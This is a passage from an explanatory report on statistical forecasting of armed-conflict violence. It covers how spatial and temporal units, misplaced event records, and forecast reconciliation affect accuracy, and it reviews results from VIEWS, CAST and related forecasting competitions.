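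Even a well-informed forecaster scores worse on a finer map or calendar. Suppose someone correctly predicts one attack in a certain Karanian province between October and December, but not where in the province or in which month. One warning for the province and the quarter would be right. Warning about the province in each of the three months would give one correct warning and two false alarms. If the province has ten grid cells, warning about every cell in every month would give one correct warning and 29 false alarms. Precision, the share of warnings that are correct, falls from 100% to 33% to 3%, although the forecaster knows the same thing each time.

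### The same attacks on different maps

The results of an analysis can change with the size of the spatial units and where their borders run. Geographers call this the *modifiable areal unit problem*. The table shows a map of 16 grid cells with two army garrisons and two attacks.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | garrison | – | – | – |
| B | – | attack | – | – |
| C | – | – | – | garrison |
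| D | – | – | attack | – |

A researcher who wants to know whether garrisons help predict attacks could divide this map in several ways:

- Single cells: neither of the two garrison cells had an attack, but two of the other 14 did. Garrisons look like a weak sign of safety.
- Square blocks of four cells: the top-left and bottom-right blocks each have a garrison and an attack, and the other two blocks have neither. Garrisons predict attacks perfectly.
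- Rows of four cells: rows A and C have a garrison and no attack, and rows B and D have an attack and no garrison. Garrisons predict peace perfectly.

Moving from cells to blocks changes the scale, meaning the size of the units, while moving from blocks to rows changes only their borders, which geographers call zoning.

Random data can produce similar reversals. In *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025) gave each cell of a 100-by-100 grid random values for three variables, so the variables should have been nearly or entirely unrelated. They merged the cells into squares of 4 to 100 cells, shifted the squares one cell east or south, and estimated the relationships again each time. In one set of runs, a variable had a significant negative relationship with the outcome across single cells but a significant positive one on most of the merged maps.

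They also reran a published study that had linked support for Brexit in the referendum to competition from imports. When they used larger regions, which are common in other studies of the vote, the link was no longer significant in some models. They recommend that researchers justify their choice of unit in advance, because checking the result on one other map is a weak safeguard.

Conflict researchers face the same problem. In Michelini's study of drought, the main result held in only a minority of the versions of the analysis, which differed in cell size and period length, among other things. Schutte and Kelling (2022) write in *A Monte Carlo analysis of false inference in spatial conflict event studies* that applied conflict research rarely accounts for such problems.

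Forecasters are in a somewhat better position than researchers looking for causes. They can test which units give the best forecasts on unseen data without deciding whether garrisons really attract attacks. But they cannot compare scores from different maps directly, because merging cells makes violence less rare and so easier to predict.

### One cell away

Suppose a forecaster warns about cell B1 on the map above, and the attack happens in neighboring B2. On a map of single cells, this counts as two mistakes, a false alarm in B1 and a miss in B2. If the cells are merged into square blocks, B1 and B2 fall in the same block and the warning is a hit. A warning about B3 would have been just as close, but it would still count as two mistakes because B3 is in a different block, at the top right.

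A forecast that narrowly misses an attack's location can score worse than a forecast of zero deaths. If an attack kills ten people in cell B2, a forecast of ten deaths in neighbouring B1 is off by ten in each cell, a total absolute error of 20. A forecast of zero everywhere has an error of ten.

Forecasters can reduce their expected error by spreading the predicted deaths over several cells. Suppose the ten deaths are equally likely to occur in B1 or B2. Forecasting five in each gives a total squared error of 50 wherever the attack happens. Forecasting all ten in one cell gives an error of either 0 or 200, an average of 100, and forecasting zero everywhere always gives 100. A model trained to minimise squared error will therefore produce a blurred map when it cannot distinguish between neighbouring cells. *The geometry of conflict* compares the VIEWS forecast for the border between Kenya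 and Somalia to a blurred photograph. The blur is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but a reader who takes each cell literally will expect fighting in too many places.

One remedy is to score forecasts at more than one scale. *The geometry of conflict* scores them first by cell and then over wider zones of merged cells, which helps to distinguish forecasts that were slightly off from those that had the wrong region.

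The cells of a uniform grid are also drawn without regard to what is in them. Cairo spans several cells, so fighting in the city could raise the death count in two or three neighbouring cells at once. Yaoundé and Douala, in Cameroon, are separate cities, and fighting in one would not reach the other in the same way. A model that learns a single average effect of neighbouring violence treats the two cases alike.

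### Dividing the calendar

Dividing time into months causes the same problem as dividing the map into cells. If a forecaster warns of an attack in October and it comes on 2 November, monthly scoring counts a false alarm and a miss, while quarterly scoring counts a hit. But if the warning is for September and the attack comes on 2 October, both count a false alarm and a miss, because October starts a new quarter.

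UCDP's threshold of 25 deaths in a calendar year has a similar effect. If 20 people die in battle in March and another 20 in April, the dispute counts as a state-based conflict. If 20 die in December and 20 in January, and the fighting then stops, it does not count in either year. The number of onsets also depends on the time unit. Karania has two onsets, in September and November, if a forecaster counts by month, but only one if the forecaster counts by quarter.

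Calendar months also differ in length. A war with a constant number of deaths per day appears to escalate every March, because March is 11% longer than February. CAST's four-week periods avoid this.

The best time interval depends partly on how quickly the two sides react to each other. Suppose the army raids a village on Monday and the rebels retaliate on Friday. In daily data, a model can learn that retaliation tends to follow a raid by four days. In weekly data, both events are in the same row and their order is lost. In hourly data, almost a hundred empty rows separate them. Thomas (2014), in *Minimizing the Effects of Temporal Aggregation on Event Data Analysis*, shows how the choice of interval affects the responses that appear in the data, and proposes a way to calculate a minimum interval. He studied relations between states, but the same reasoning applies to a government and a rebel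 group.

Most forecasters use months because UCDP releases provisional data every month and because shorter periods would contain even more zeros.

### Events in the wrong cell

A finer map is useful only if the events are in the right cells. In *Race to the bottom* (2022), Cook and Weidmann found that coders could not place 58,353 of the 142,902 events in UCDP's dataset (41%) more precisely than a district. The share was 24% in a dataset on social unrest in Africa and 20% in one on terrorism.

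An event with an imprecise location still gets a single point on the map, usually the province's centre if the report names only the province. Five attacks in different parts of a province can therefore all go into the central cell, which then looks like a hot spot. A model trained on these records learns to forecast more violence there, and it may even score well because the next vague report will probably go into the same cell.

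Even an attack that UCDP places within 25 km of a village can be recorded in the wrong PRIO-GRID cell. If the attack was equally likely to have happened anywhere within that distance, there is about a 35% chance that it happened in a different cell from the village.

Cook and Weidmann point out that dropping vaguely reported events replaces one error with another, because the remaining events are not a representative sample. Reports are more precise near cities, for instance, so remote areas would look more peaceful than they are. Most studies that use PRIO-GRID keep as many events as possible.

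Cook and Weidmann used simulated data to measure how much misplaced events matter. They created 900 places in 100 regions and made violence depend on a predictor with a known effect. When all the data were accurate, a model of the individual places estimated that effect correctly. When they shuffled the violent events among the places within a region, the model's estimates quickly became too low. Analysing whole regions avoided this problem because every event was still in the right region, but merging the places sometimes made the estimates too high.

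Moving events around inside a region did no harm only when the predictor had the same value everywhere in that region. But such a predictor cannot help a forecaster choose between places there.

They then used real data, 630 events from Afghanistan in 2011 that UCDP had located exactly. They estimated how strongly population density was linked to violence, first with cells of 0.1 degrees (about 11 km from north to south) and then with cells of 0.6 degrees. They repeated both estimates after moving every event a random distance of up to 0.3 degrees in each direction.

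| | 0.1-degree cells | 0.6-degree cells |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | 6,582 | 221 |
| Cells with violence | 5% | 40% |
| Strength of the link, original locations | 2.72 | 2.51 |
| Strength of the link, events moved | 1.16 | 1.99 |

With the events in their original locations, the link was nearly the same on both maps. Moving the events weakened it by almost 60% on the fine map and by about 20% on the coarse one.

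This is weaker evidence against PRIO-GRID than the paper's title may suggest, because PRIO-GRID's 0.5-degree cells are nearly as large as the coarse map's. The test also put the fine map at a disadvantage, since moving events that far puts about 97% of them in a different 0.1-degree cell. The test mainly shows that forecasters have little to gain from maps much finer than PRIO-GRID until event locations are recorded more accurately. Even at 0.6 degrees, location errors made a useful predictor look weaker than it was.

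Cook and Weidmann also mention *point process models*, which estimate the rate of events at every point on the map instead of in cells. Researchers can give each event its own margin of error, but the models still need predictors that vary from place to place.

### Predictors that are the same in every cell

Many predictors are available only by country and year. Karania has 100 grid cells, so its infant mortality rate for 2025 is repeated in 1,200 rows of a monthly table, one for each cell and month. The rate may help a model rank Karania above its neighbours, but it cannot help the model distinguish one cell from another, or March from October.

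When Hegre and colleagues added national predictors to the cell models in the 2019 version of VIEWS, the forecasts rose for places in Angola and Zimbabwe and fell for places in Namibia and Botswana. These predictors help when comparing places in different countries, but within Angola only local information can distinguish one cell from another.

Some data that look local are national figures spread over a map. Cook and Weidmann describe a widely used dataset of economic output by grid cell. For the United States it draws on official figures for small areas, but for Nigeria, which has 327 PRIO-GRID cells, there were no regional economic data. The map is therefore likely to be worst in poor countries, where wars are more common.

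Mittermaier and colleagues note that local and monthly data on social and political conditions are often missing or arrive too late for a forecast. Often the record of past violence is the only detailed information that changes from month to month, which helps explain why models rely on it so heavily. To address this, they trained separate models for different regions, so that a forecaster could use a good dataset that covers only one region. The regional models did slightly worse than a single model for the whole area, and a mixture of the two did about as well as the single model. But they had not yet added any regional datasets, so the test shows only that splitting the map does little harm to the forecasts.

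### Cells, borders and provinces

PRIO-GRID assigns each border cell to the country that covers most of it, so a model can match fighting in a neighbouring country with Karania's income and institutions. Many rebel groups operate near borders, so this mismatch affects some of the most important cells.

The cell and country records in the VIEWS data can also cover different periods. The cells in what is now South Sudan have records for the whole period of the data, but the country-level table includes only months in which a country existed, so South Sudan's records there start with its independence in 2011.

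Officials rarely make decisions by grid cell. Governors run provinces and aid agencies plan by district, so someone has to convert the forecasts to those units. Suppose the forecast for a cell is 12 deaths, and two-thirds of the cell's area is in a northern province but 90% of its people live in the neighbouring one. Splitting the deaths by area gives the northern province eight, while splitting them by population gives it about one. Neither rule is clearly right, because battles do not always happen where people live.

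Forecasts by province, like those from CAST, avoid the conversion, but provinces vary greatly in size. A large province will have more events than a small one even if it is no more dangerous for the people in it. Governments also redraw provincial boundaries. Indonesia has created so many new local units that researchers who study them over time have to use an old map. Grid cells never change, which is one reason researchers like them.

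### Where but not when

Fine forecasts may struggle because local data are poor, in which case better data should fix the problem. Samuel Bazzi and five co-authors tested this in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, a 2019 working paper published in a journal in 2022. They chose Colombia and Indonesia because the two countries had some of the best local data in the developing world. The Indonesian violence records came from 120 local newspapers. The Colombian ones came from 25 newspapers and a network of Catholic priests, who reported from areas that journalists seldom reached.

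The researchers divided Colombia into 1,023 municipalities and the parts of Indonesia they covered into about 2,000 subdistricts, most with a few tens of thousands of people. They collected more than 350 predictors for each one, such as terrain, ethnic make-up, crop prices, rainfall and election results. They forecast violence one year ahead, using only earlier data, for 2008 to 2014 in Indonesia and 1998 to 2005 in Colombia. The targets included *hot spots*, which are places with at least five violent incidents in a year, and sharp rises of about four or five incidents over the previous year.

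| | Indonesia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| Hot spots, share of all cases | 12.7% | 8.3% |
| ROC area for hot spots | 0.935 | 0.916 |
| Hot spots caught | 61% | 44% |
| Sharp rises, share of all cases | 3.3% | 4.5% |
| ROC area for sharp rises | 0.841 | 0.798 |
| Sharp rises caught | 5% | 5% |

The shares of hot spots caught are for the threshold that gave the most correct predictions overall. At that threshold, about three-quarters of the hot-spot warnings in Indonesia and a little over 60% of those in Colombia were right. That is accurate enough for a government deciding where to station police.

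The forecasts of sharp rises were far less useful. Because these events are so rare, the threshold that gives the most correct forecasts produces very few warnings, so 5% understates the share of rises the model could catch. The researchers also tried a much lower threshold, at which the model caught 96% of the sharp rises in Indonesia. But it raised a warning in about two-thirds of the cases with no sharp rise, so fewer than one in 20 warnings was right.

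A model that used only fixed traits, such as terrain and distance from cities, predicted sharp rises in violence in Indonesia almost as well as the full model, with a ROC area of 0.840 compared with 0.841. Fixed traits can identify the places with a lot of violence, where the number of incidents is most likely to jump by five, but they cannot predict the year in which violence will rise.

The researchers then forecast how far each year's violence would depart from that place's own past average, which removed the differences between places. In Indonesia, the model explained about 1% of the variation. In Colombia, it did slightly worse than forecasting the average every time.

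The researchers offer several possible explanations. Outbreaks may depend on chance events that no dataset records. Governments may send troops where they expect trouble and so prevent it, which would make a correct warning look wrong. The records may also be too short, because a model trained on a few calm years has no price crash to learn from. In support of this last explanation, data on weather, disasters and prices were more useful when the team trained the model on half of the places and tested it on the other half, using all years for both. But in that test the model could use what happened in one half of the places to predict the other half in the same year, and a forecaster doesn't have that information in advance.

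The study also used yearly rather than monthly data, because few of the predictors changed more than once a year and monthly data would have contained many more zeros. It therefore cannot show whether faster-changing predictors, such as news reports, would improve the timing of forecasts. It does show that hundreds of detailed local predictors can make forecasts more precise about place but not about time if most of them change slowly.

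### Making the levels agree

Because forecasts get less reliable as the units get smaller, most systems forecast at more than one level. A country forecast can draw on national politics, and errors in one province can cancel out errors in another. Province and cell forecasts show where the violence is likely to be. But if a model forecasts each level separately, the forecasts for the smaller units usually don't sum to the forecast for the country.

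Suppose a country has three provinces, with forecasts of 10, 4 and 2 events, and a separate forecast of 22 for the country as a whole. The provinces add up to only 16. *Hierarchical reconciliation* adjusts all four forecasts until they agree, while changing them as little as possible. If every forecast counts equally, the new province forecasts *a*, *b* and *c* are the numbers that minimise

(a − 10)² + (b − 4)² + (c − 2)² + (a + b + c − 22)²

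The solution splits the gap of six into four equal parts. Each province goes up by 1.5 and the country goes down by 1.5. The provinces are then 11.5, 5.5 and 3.5, which add up to the country's new figure of 20.5.

Equal weights can produce odd results. The smallest province's forecast rises by 75% and the largest's by only 15%. If the country forecast had been 4 instead of 22, each province's forecast would have fallen by three events, leaving the smallest at minus one, so a working system needs a rule to prevent negative forecasts.

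Weighting by past errors adjusts the less reliable forecasts more. Suppose the average squared errors have been 9, 1 and 1 for the three provinces and 4 for the country. Dividing the gap of six in those proportions raises the largest province's forecast by 3.6 and the other two by 0.4 each, and lowers the country's by 1.6. The provincial forecasts become 13.6, 4.4 and 2.4, which add up to the new country forecast of 20.4.

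CAST reconciles its forecasts for provinces, countries and the world in this way, and also makes its forecasts for battles, explosions and attacks on civilians add up to its forecast for all organised violence. ACLED uses a method called MinTraceSparse, which it says keeps the adjustments as small as possible under a "weighted loss function", but it does not say where the weights come from. Such methods often base the weights on past errors, as in the example, though some versions use only the number of provinces under each total.

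The simpler scaling rule in the 2022 version of VIEWS would multiply all three province forecasts by the same number, giving 13.75, 5.5 and 2.75, which add up to 22. The rule never produces a negative forecast, but it relies completely on the country model. If the cell models detect the start of a new conflict and the country model does not, the scaling lowers the cell forecasts.

### How much of the world the fine maps cover

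The VIEWS grid still covers only Africa and the Middle East. In July 2024, Hegre and colleagues expected a worldwide grid to be ready in 2025. In February 2026, PRIO reported that this required extensively rewriting the database the team had built in 2020 and 2021, which had also become extremely hard to maintain, partly because of staff changes. The team had tested the core of a replacement and planned to start using parts of it before the current project ends.

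The limit comes from the VIEWS software, not the conflict records, since UCDP gives coordinates for events everywhere. Local forecasts from conflictforecast.org and CAST already extend beyond those two regions, but neither is a direct substitute for a detailed map of the wars in Ukraine, Myanmar or Colombia. Conflictforecast.org gives the chance of any death within 12 months, which is already close to 100% along an active front line. CAST counts events, so a skirmish without casualties adds as much as a battle that kills hundreds.

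## How well have the forecasts done?

Most scores so far come from retrospective tests. Even if a model never uses the test years, the researchers know what happened in them, and this can influence the data and methods they choose. A true-future test avoids this because forecasters submit their numbers before the events happen. The VIEWS team has run two such tests as public competitions. VIEWS and CAST also publish live forecasts, which anyone can later compare with UCDP's and ACLED's counts.

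### The first competition, 2020 to 2021

In March 2020, the VIEWS team invited researchers to forecast changes in deaths from state-based conflict in African countries and grid cells. Participants had until the end of September to submit forecasts for October 2020 to March 2021.

The organisers have described the result in two ways. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) wrote in *The Results of a Prediction Competition* that models could predict changes in deaths better than a baseline. Hegre and colleagues (2025) wrote that a forecast of "no change" beat most of the models on common scores. The choice of score probably explains the difference, since no team beat "no change" on TADDA but even a simple rule did on squared error. The entries therefore contained some information about future changes, but not enough to beat "no change" on every score.

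The organisers also combined all the entries into one forecast, which was significantly better than the average entry. This is weak evidence of skill if the combination is a plain average and the score is squared error, because the combination can then never do worse than the average entry. Suppose one team forecasts no deaths and another forecasts ten. If four people die, the teams' squared errors average 26, while the mean forecast of five has a squared error of 1. If 20 people die, the teams' squared errors average 250, while the mean forecast's is 225. Combining forecasts is still useful, since nobody knows beforehand which entry will be best. But a comparison with the best entry, or with a forecast of "no change", would be a better test of skill.

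On 4 November 2020, a month into the forecast period, war broke out between Ethiopia's government and forces in the northern region of Tigray. The entries' main weakness was forecasting sudden changes like this. Hegre and colleagues write that even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful. Vesco and colleagues found that models capturing how conflicts recur over time and cluster on the map did particularly well, even with few predictors. They also judged complex models perhaps the best single tools for forecasting deaths.

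### The 2023/24 challenge

For the next competition, 13 teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts, this time as probability distributions. They used data up to April 2024 to forecast deaths from state-based conflict in each month from July 2024 to June 2025.

PRIO reported the standings in February 2025, when UCDP's data covered at most seven of the 12 months. The organisers' 12-month baseline was ahead of every team for both countries and cells. The closest models for countries were a Markov model and a regression model for counts, both fairly simple compared with the neural networks other teams entered. For cells, the closest were the tree-based models of Mittermaier and colleagues.

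Mittermaier and colleagues later reported that VIEWS had ranked their models first among all contributions for cells in the true-future test. They do not say whether the models also beat the 12-month rule, which was a benchmark and not a contribution.

Hegre and colleagues had planned a full evaluation article for autumn 2025, along with a verdict from a committee of two forecasting experts, a German foreign ministry official and a former UN humanitarian official. The committee could also reward qualities that the scores don't measure, such as how easily others can replicate the work. PRIO says in its report on 2025 that the challenge ended with a closing event for the teams. It lists the teams' papers and the article on the challenge's design among the results, but no evaluation article.

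The retrospective scores of Mittermaier and colleagues look better. The table gives the average CRPS for cells in each test year. Lower scores are better.

| Year | Mittermaier and colleagues' main model | Past 12 months | Past 12 months, with neighbours | All zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.192 | 0.147 | 0.144 |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.107 | 0.115 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.128 | 0.123 | 0.132 |
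| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.930 | 0.928 | 0.940 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.142 | 1.131 | 1.138 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.524 | 0.250 | 0.224 |

The model beat all three rules in all six years, including each year's best rule, which a forecaster could not have identified in advance. The test was fairly strict, because the researchers tuned the model only on data up to October 2017.

The same approach may have trailed the 12-month rule in early 2025 partly because the rule does well when a year resembles the one before. The rule did very badly in 2023 because the war in Ethiopia had just ended, but 2024 probably suited it because the wars in Sudan and Gaza continued from the year before. The February standings also covered only part of one year, and a single battle can change them. The rebel group M23 captured Goma, in eastern Congo, at the end of January 2025, and the heaviest fighting may have come too late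 to be included.

The ignorance scores in the paper also exaggerate the model's lead over the 12-month rule. The rule has only 12 draws, so the 11 imaginary draws that the score adds greatly increase its penalty. For a cell with 12 peaceful months, the rule gives zero deaths a probability of 13/23, or 57%, and receives a penalty of 0.82 even if peace holds. A forecast of zero with 1,000 draws would receive a penalty of 0.014. This is why the 12-month rule averages 0.86 in the paper and the model 0.077. The version of the rule with neighbours, which has 108 draws, averages 0.18 there but 0.09 in the article by Hegre and colleagues, who probably gave it more draws. The model's score is still better than 0.09, but only slightly.

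Mittermaier and colleagues also ranked their main model against five simple rules in each country. Across all countries, it came fifth out of six on the CRPS. About half of the countries had no deaths in a typical test year, and most of the rules forecast zero deaths for a country with no past violence. Those rules tie for first if the country stays peaceful, while the model comes last because it always gives deaths a small probability. When the researchers kept only the countries and years with deaths, their model ranked first.

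The ranking for violent countries is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the countries by their outcome. A forecaster who predicted ten deaths a month everywhere would do badly overall but might rank first among the countries where people died. A fairer test would select countries by something known beforehand, such as whether they had been at peace for the past ten years.

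One year's ranking is also a poor guide to the next year's. When Mittermaier and colleagues used past scores to choose between regional and general versions of their model, scores from the last one or two years led to worse choices than scores from the last three. They attribute this to large swings in performance from year to year. The system that won a test on July 2024 to June 2025 may therefore not be the best one to use in 2027.

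### VIEWS's live forecasts

PRIO (2025) describes the track record of VIEWS as strong because it correctly identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of the ten in 2024. This is far better than picking ten countries at random from a list of 35, the number with state-based conflicts in 2025, which would get about three right. A more useful comparison is with repeating the previous year's top ten, but PRIO does not say how many that would have got right. For 2023 it would have been at most eight, because the wars in Sudan and Gaza began that year, in April and October, and neither place had been among the ten deadliest in 2022, so repeating the list might have matched or beaten VIEWS.

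A list of country names also doesn't show errors in the predicted number of deaths. In late 2025, PRIO published VIEWS forecasts for the ten countries predicted to have the most deaths in 2026. The table compares the forecasts for the top three with two death counts for 2025, the provisional count that PRIO cited at the time and the final count. Gunnarsson reported the final count for Ukraine, and NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026) reported it for the other two countries.

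| Country | Forecast for 2026 | Provisional count for 2025 | Final count for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 28,300 | 59,600 | 94,700 |
| Palestine/Israel | 7,700 | 14,000 | 14,400 |
| Sudan | 4,300 | 7,200 | 12,200 |

The provisional counts apparently ran only to October. The final counts cover whole wars, so the figure for Ukraine includes deaths on Russian soil, which VIEWS assigns to Russia. The seven other forecasts ranged from 2,000 deaths in Pakistan to 1,200 in Burkina Faso, with Nigeria, Ethiopia, Somalia, Syria and Yemen in between. The three countries with the highest forecasts were also the sites of the three deadliest state-based wars of 2025, in the same order.

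PRIO says the figures are low because the model allows for the possibility that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza will end, and because its forecasts tend to be conservative. The chance of peace cannot explain much of the gap for Ukraine. The provisional count implies about 6,000 deaths a month. For the expected total for the year to fall to 28,300 at that rate, the war would need roughly a one-in-five chance of stopping each month, or more than a 90% chance of stopping by the end of the year, a probability few observers would have given.

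The training method is a more likely explanation. The 2022 version of VIEWS was trained on the logarithm of deaths plus one, and the current version may be too. Suppose a country has a 90% chance of 6,000 deaths next month and a 10% chance of none. The mean is 5,400, but the average logarithm is 0.9 × 8.7, or about 7.8, which converts back to only about 2,500 deaths. The small chance of no deaths cuts the forecast by more than half, which is close to the shortfall for Ukraine. The VIEWS team corrects for this error with a curve fitted to past forecasts, but the data include few wars as large as Ukraine's.

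Such forecasts can still rank countries correctly, but they are a poor basis for planning how much aid a war will require. Ukraine also affects the overall error more than any other country, because its war caused 62% of the world's battle deaths in 2025.

The forecast for Sudan had more than doubled in a month, so the previous one must have been below about 2,150 deaths, although UCDP had already recorded thousands that year. The forecast rose after the model received the data for October, when the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, captured El Fasher. Hegre called the new forecast "a clear warning bell" for anyone working on Sudan, but it came after the city had fallen and was a warning about what might follow.

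The clearest error so far in the list for 2026 is that it left out Lebanon. Our World in Data, which republishes UCDP's provisional figures, reports 3,346 state-based deaths there from January to June 2026. That figure includes only people UCDP could not classify as fighters or civilians, so the full toll is at least that high. It already exceeds the full-year forecasts for seven of the ten countries on the list.

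The list also left out Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. The same data include about 720 deaths of unclassified people in the Middle East, outside civil wars, from January to March. Most of these deaths are probably from that war, but the count is too incomplete to show whether Iran belongs among the ten deadliest countries.

We can't yet judge the accuracy of the ten forecasts from UCDP's provisional data for 2026, as the 2025 figures show. Ukraine had 59,600 deaths in the first ten months of 2025, a pace of about 71,500 for the year, but the final count for the war was 94,700. Part of the difference is deaths in Russia, where UCDP recorded 10,243 between August 2024 and July 2025, according to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*. The remaining 13,000 or so probably came from later additions and heavier fighting at the end of the year.

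### Ukraine, Ethiopia and Sudan

Three large wars since 2020 show different ways in which a forecast can fail. When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the country had already had eight years of low-level fighting in the east. A forecast that people would die there in the next month would have been correct but useless, because the surprise was the scale. Nothing in Ukraine's recent death counts pointed to tens of thousands of deaths. Conflictforecast.org excludes invasions by other states, so this war was outside its target.

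The forecasters' data did not include the warning signs of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia had gathered more than 100,000 troops near the border, commercial satellites had photographed them, and American officials had warned publicly for weeks that an attack was likely, though many European officials and the Ukrainian government doubted it. A model with monthly data on troop positions might have raised its forecast, but it would have had few similar build-ups to learn from, and some of those ended without a war. In spring 2021, for example, Russia massed troops near Ukraine and then withdrew many of them.

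The start of the Tigray war in Ethiopia in November 2020 was a surprise, and so was the truce that ended it two years later. The scores for the years in between are hard to interpret. Mittermaier and colleagues' forecasts for 2022 used data up to October 2021, when the war was almost a year old, yet their error was less than 1% lower than the error from forecasting zero everywhere.

Much of that error comes from how the deaths were recorded. Dividing the average squared error of an all-zeros forecast by its average error gives a lower limit for the largest death count in the data. For 2022 that limit is about 86,600, so UCDP's data must assign at least that many deaths to one grid cell in one month, which no sensible forecaster would have predicted. Coders probably had a total for a long campaign and could not divide it by place and date, as happened with the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea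 in 2000.

Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces seized power together in a 2021 coup and began fighting each other in April 2023. A model could easily have rated Sudan as dangerous because of its long record of violence. But that record contained little fighting between these two forces and little in the capital, Khartoum, where the war began. A model trained on the locations of past deaths would have put most of the risk in the wrong part of the country.

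A perfect forecast of state-based deaths would still have left out most of the people killed in Sudan in 2025, because that category excludes massacres of civilians. According to NPR, the massacres after the fall of El Fasher killed tens of thousands of civilians.

### CAST and the Canadian challenge

ACLED's CAST forecasts events, and ACLED was not among the 13 teams in the VIEWS challenge, so the scores of CAST and VIEWS are not directly comparable. ACLED (2024) forecast 12,368 events worldwide for January 2024 and listed the ten countries it expected to be most violent.

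A world total is easy to forecast because errors in different places cancel out. If CAST forecasts 20 events in each of two provinces, and 5 happen in one and 35 in the other, the total is exactly right even though both provincial forecasts are badly wrong. A useful accuracy figure would therefore have to cover provinces and include a comparison with a simple rule, such as repeating the last four weeks.

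A forecast's score also depends on when it is checked. ACLED's count for one week in Africa in June 2024 almost doubled over the next six months as late reports arrived. A forecast of 800 events for that week would have looked far too high at the end of June and slightly too low by Christmas. Anyone who scores CAST soon after the forecast period will tend to find that it predicts too much violence, even if it is accurate.

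A user could also check how many of the later counts fall inside CAST's published ranges, and do this separately for provinces that had been quiet.

Canada's Department of National Defence and the Canadian Armed Forces started another competition, Fast Forward, in 2024. Ten teams are forecasting deaths in armed conflict from public data. Their systems must also explain the forecasts automatically, which neither VIEWS competition required. VIEWS supplied the teams' training data and helped with the evaluation. In February 2026, PRIO expected the challenge to end later that year.

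All ten teams started from the same data, so differences between their scores should mostly reflect their methods. However, VIEWS supplied the data and helped with the evaluation, so the Canadian results will not be fully independent of the VIEWS approach to measuring conflict.

### People as forecasters

Few tests compare conflict models with human forecasters on the same questions, and the closest evidence comes from forecasting more generally. *ForecastBench*, a test of AI forecasting presented in 2025, has a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about future events. On a random sample of 200, expert forecasters did better than the best language model, and the difference was statistically significant. Language models have improved much since then, so the result may no longer hold. It is also weak evidence about systems such as VIEWS, which are statistical models built for one task.

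A fair contest between experts and VIEWS would be difficult to arrange. VIEWS covers about 190 countries every month, or around 2,300 country forecasts a year for a single horizon. No expert could think carefully about that many, so organisers would have to choose a smaller set. If they chose countries in the news, the experts would make forecasts only where there was already a reason to worry. They could not raise false alarms about quiet countries, and false alarms are the models' main weakness in those countries.

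The warnings about Ukraine are limited as evidence in the same way. American intelligence was right about the invasion, but a full assessment would also count the invasions that officials expected and that never came, and many of those judgements are secret. The errors of forecasting models are at least fully public.

Experts can interpret events that are too rare for a model to learn from, such as a troop build-up or a broken promise between two generals, while a model applies the same rule to every country, including those that no expert is watching. One useful test would be to give experts the model's forecasts, let them change the numbers, and score both versions. Country experts in the EU's process already add their judgement to an index, so officials could run such a test if they kept the figures from before and after.

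### Is there a limit?

Forecasters disagree about how far their models can improve. Mittermaier and colleagues trace the sceptical case partly to two articles from 2017. In one, Thomas Chadefaux questioned whether conflict is systematic enough to predict, given its complexity and the unpredictable people involved. In the other, Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann asked whether it was time to adjust expectations. All three researchers also pointed to the poor quality of much of the data and the risk that lessons from past wars may not apply to future ones.

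Gunnarsson reports that the number of conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most in UCDP's records, which begin in 1946. They included fighting between India and Pakistan, Iran and Israel, and Thailand and Cambodia. Most forecasting models are trained on data that start around 1990, and nearly all wars in those years were civil wars. The models therefore have few examples of one state attacking another, and more years of civil war data would not fix this.

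Strategic behaviour is also likely to limit how accurate forecasts can be. A government that plans a surprise attack tries to hide it. If the other side sees the attack coming, it may strengthen its defences or make concessions, and the war may never start. The wars that do break out will therefore include many that somebody failed to foresee.

The sceptics' case is strongest for long horizons. *The geometry of conflict* tests forecasts only up to six months ahead, partly on the grounds that 12 months probably exceeds the theoretical limit for reliable forecasts of how violence will change. The study did not test this claim.

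The optimists reply that much of what looks like chance is missing information. Statisticians distinguish between uncertainty that no amount of data could remove, such as the next roll of a die, and uncertainty that comes from not knowing something, such as the value of a face-down card. Mittermaier and colleagues argue that some of the apparent randomness of war is of the second kind, because data are missing on factors such as the main actors' motives. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine fits this description, since the plan existed and some governments had found out about it. The outbreak of war in Sudan may have been closer to a die roll, if neither general had firmly decided to fight.

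Current forecasts are far from perfect and could improve if the missing information can be found. Using simulations, Mittermaier and colleagues calculated that a nearly perfect forecast for cells would have an average CRPS of about 0.007 for a year like 2018 and 0.010 for one like 2023. Their main model closed about 10% of the gap between a forecast of all zeros and the nearly perfect forecast in 2018, and about 4% in 2023.

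Better methods have already extracted information that older ones missed. Von der Maase's HydraNet used only past violence, yet it ranked cells better than the 2020 version of VIEWS, which had many more predictors. Mittermaier and colleagues suggest adding regional data, such as those collected by the West African organisation ECOWAS, and correcting extreme values in the death counts. They also propose withholding forecasts that are too uncertain to be useful. This would make the remaining forecasts more reliable but leave gaps where users most want an answer.

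Adding new data has had mixed results. Drought, commodity prices and slowly changing national conditions improved short-term forecasts little or not at all once a model had a detailed record of violence. News reports, however, greatly improved forecasts of outbreaks after a long peace. So at least one apparent limit on forecasting, the inability to distinguish among countries with no recent violence, came from a lack of suitable data. There is stronger evidence of a limit on predicting timing. Mittermaier and colleagues, like the researchers who studied Colombia and Indonesia, found that their models predicted where people would die better than when.

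The Canadian challenge could provide some evidence on this dispute. If ten teams apply different methods to the same data and get nearly equal scores, better methods alone are unlikely to reduce the remaining error by much. That error could still come from chance or from missing data. To find out which, the organisers of a future competition could give half of the teams an extra source, such as satellite records of troop movements, and see whether those teams forecast outbreaks better.

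## Who uses the forecasts, and what happens after a warning?

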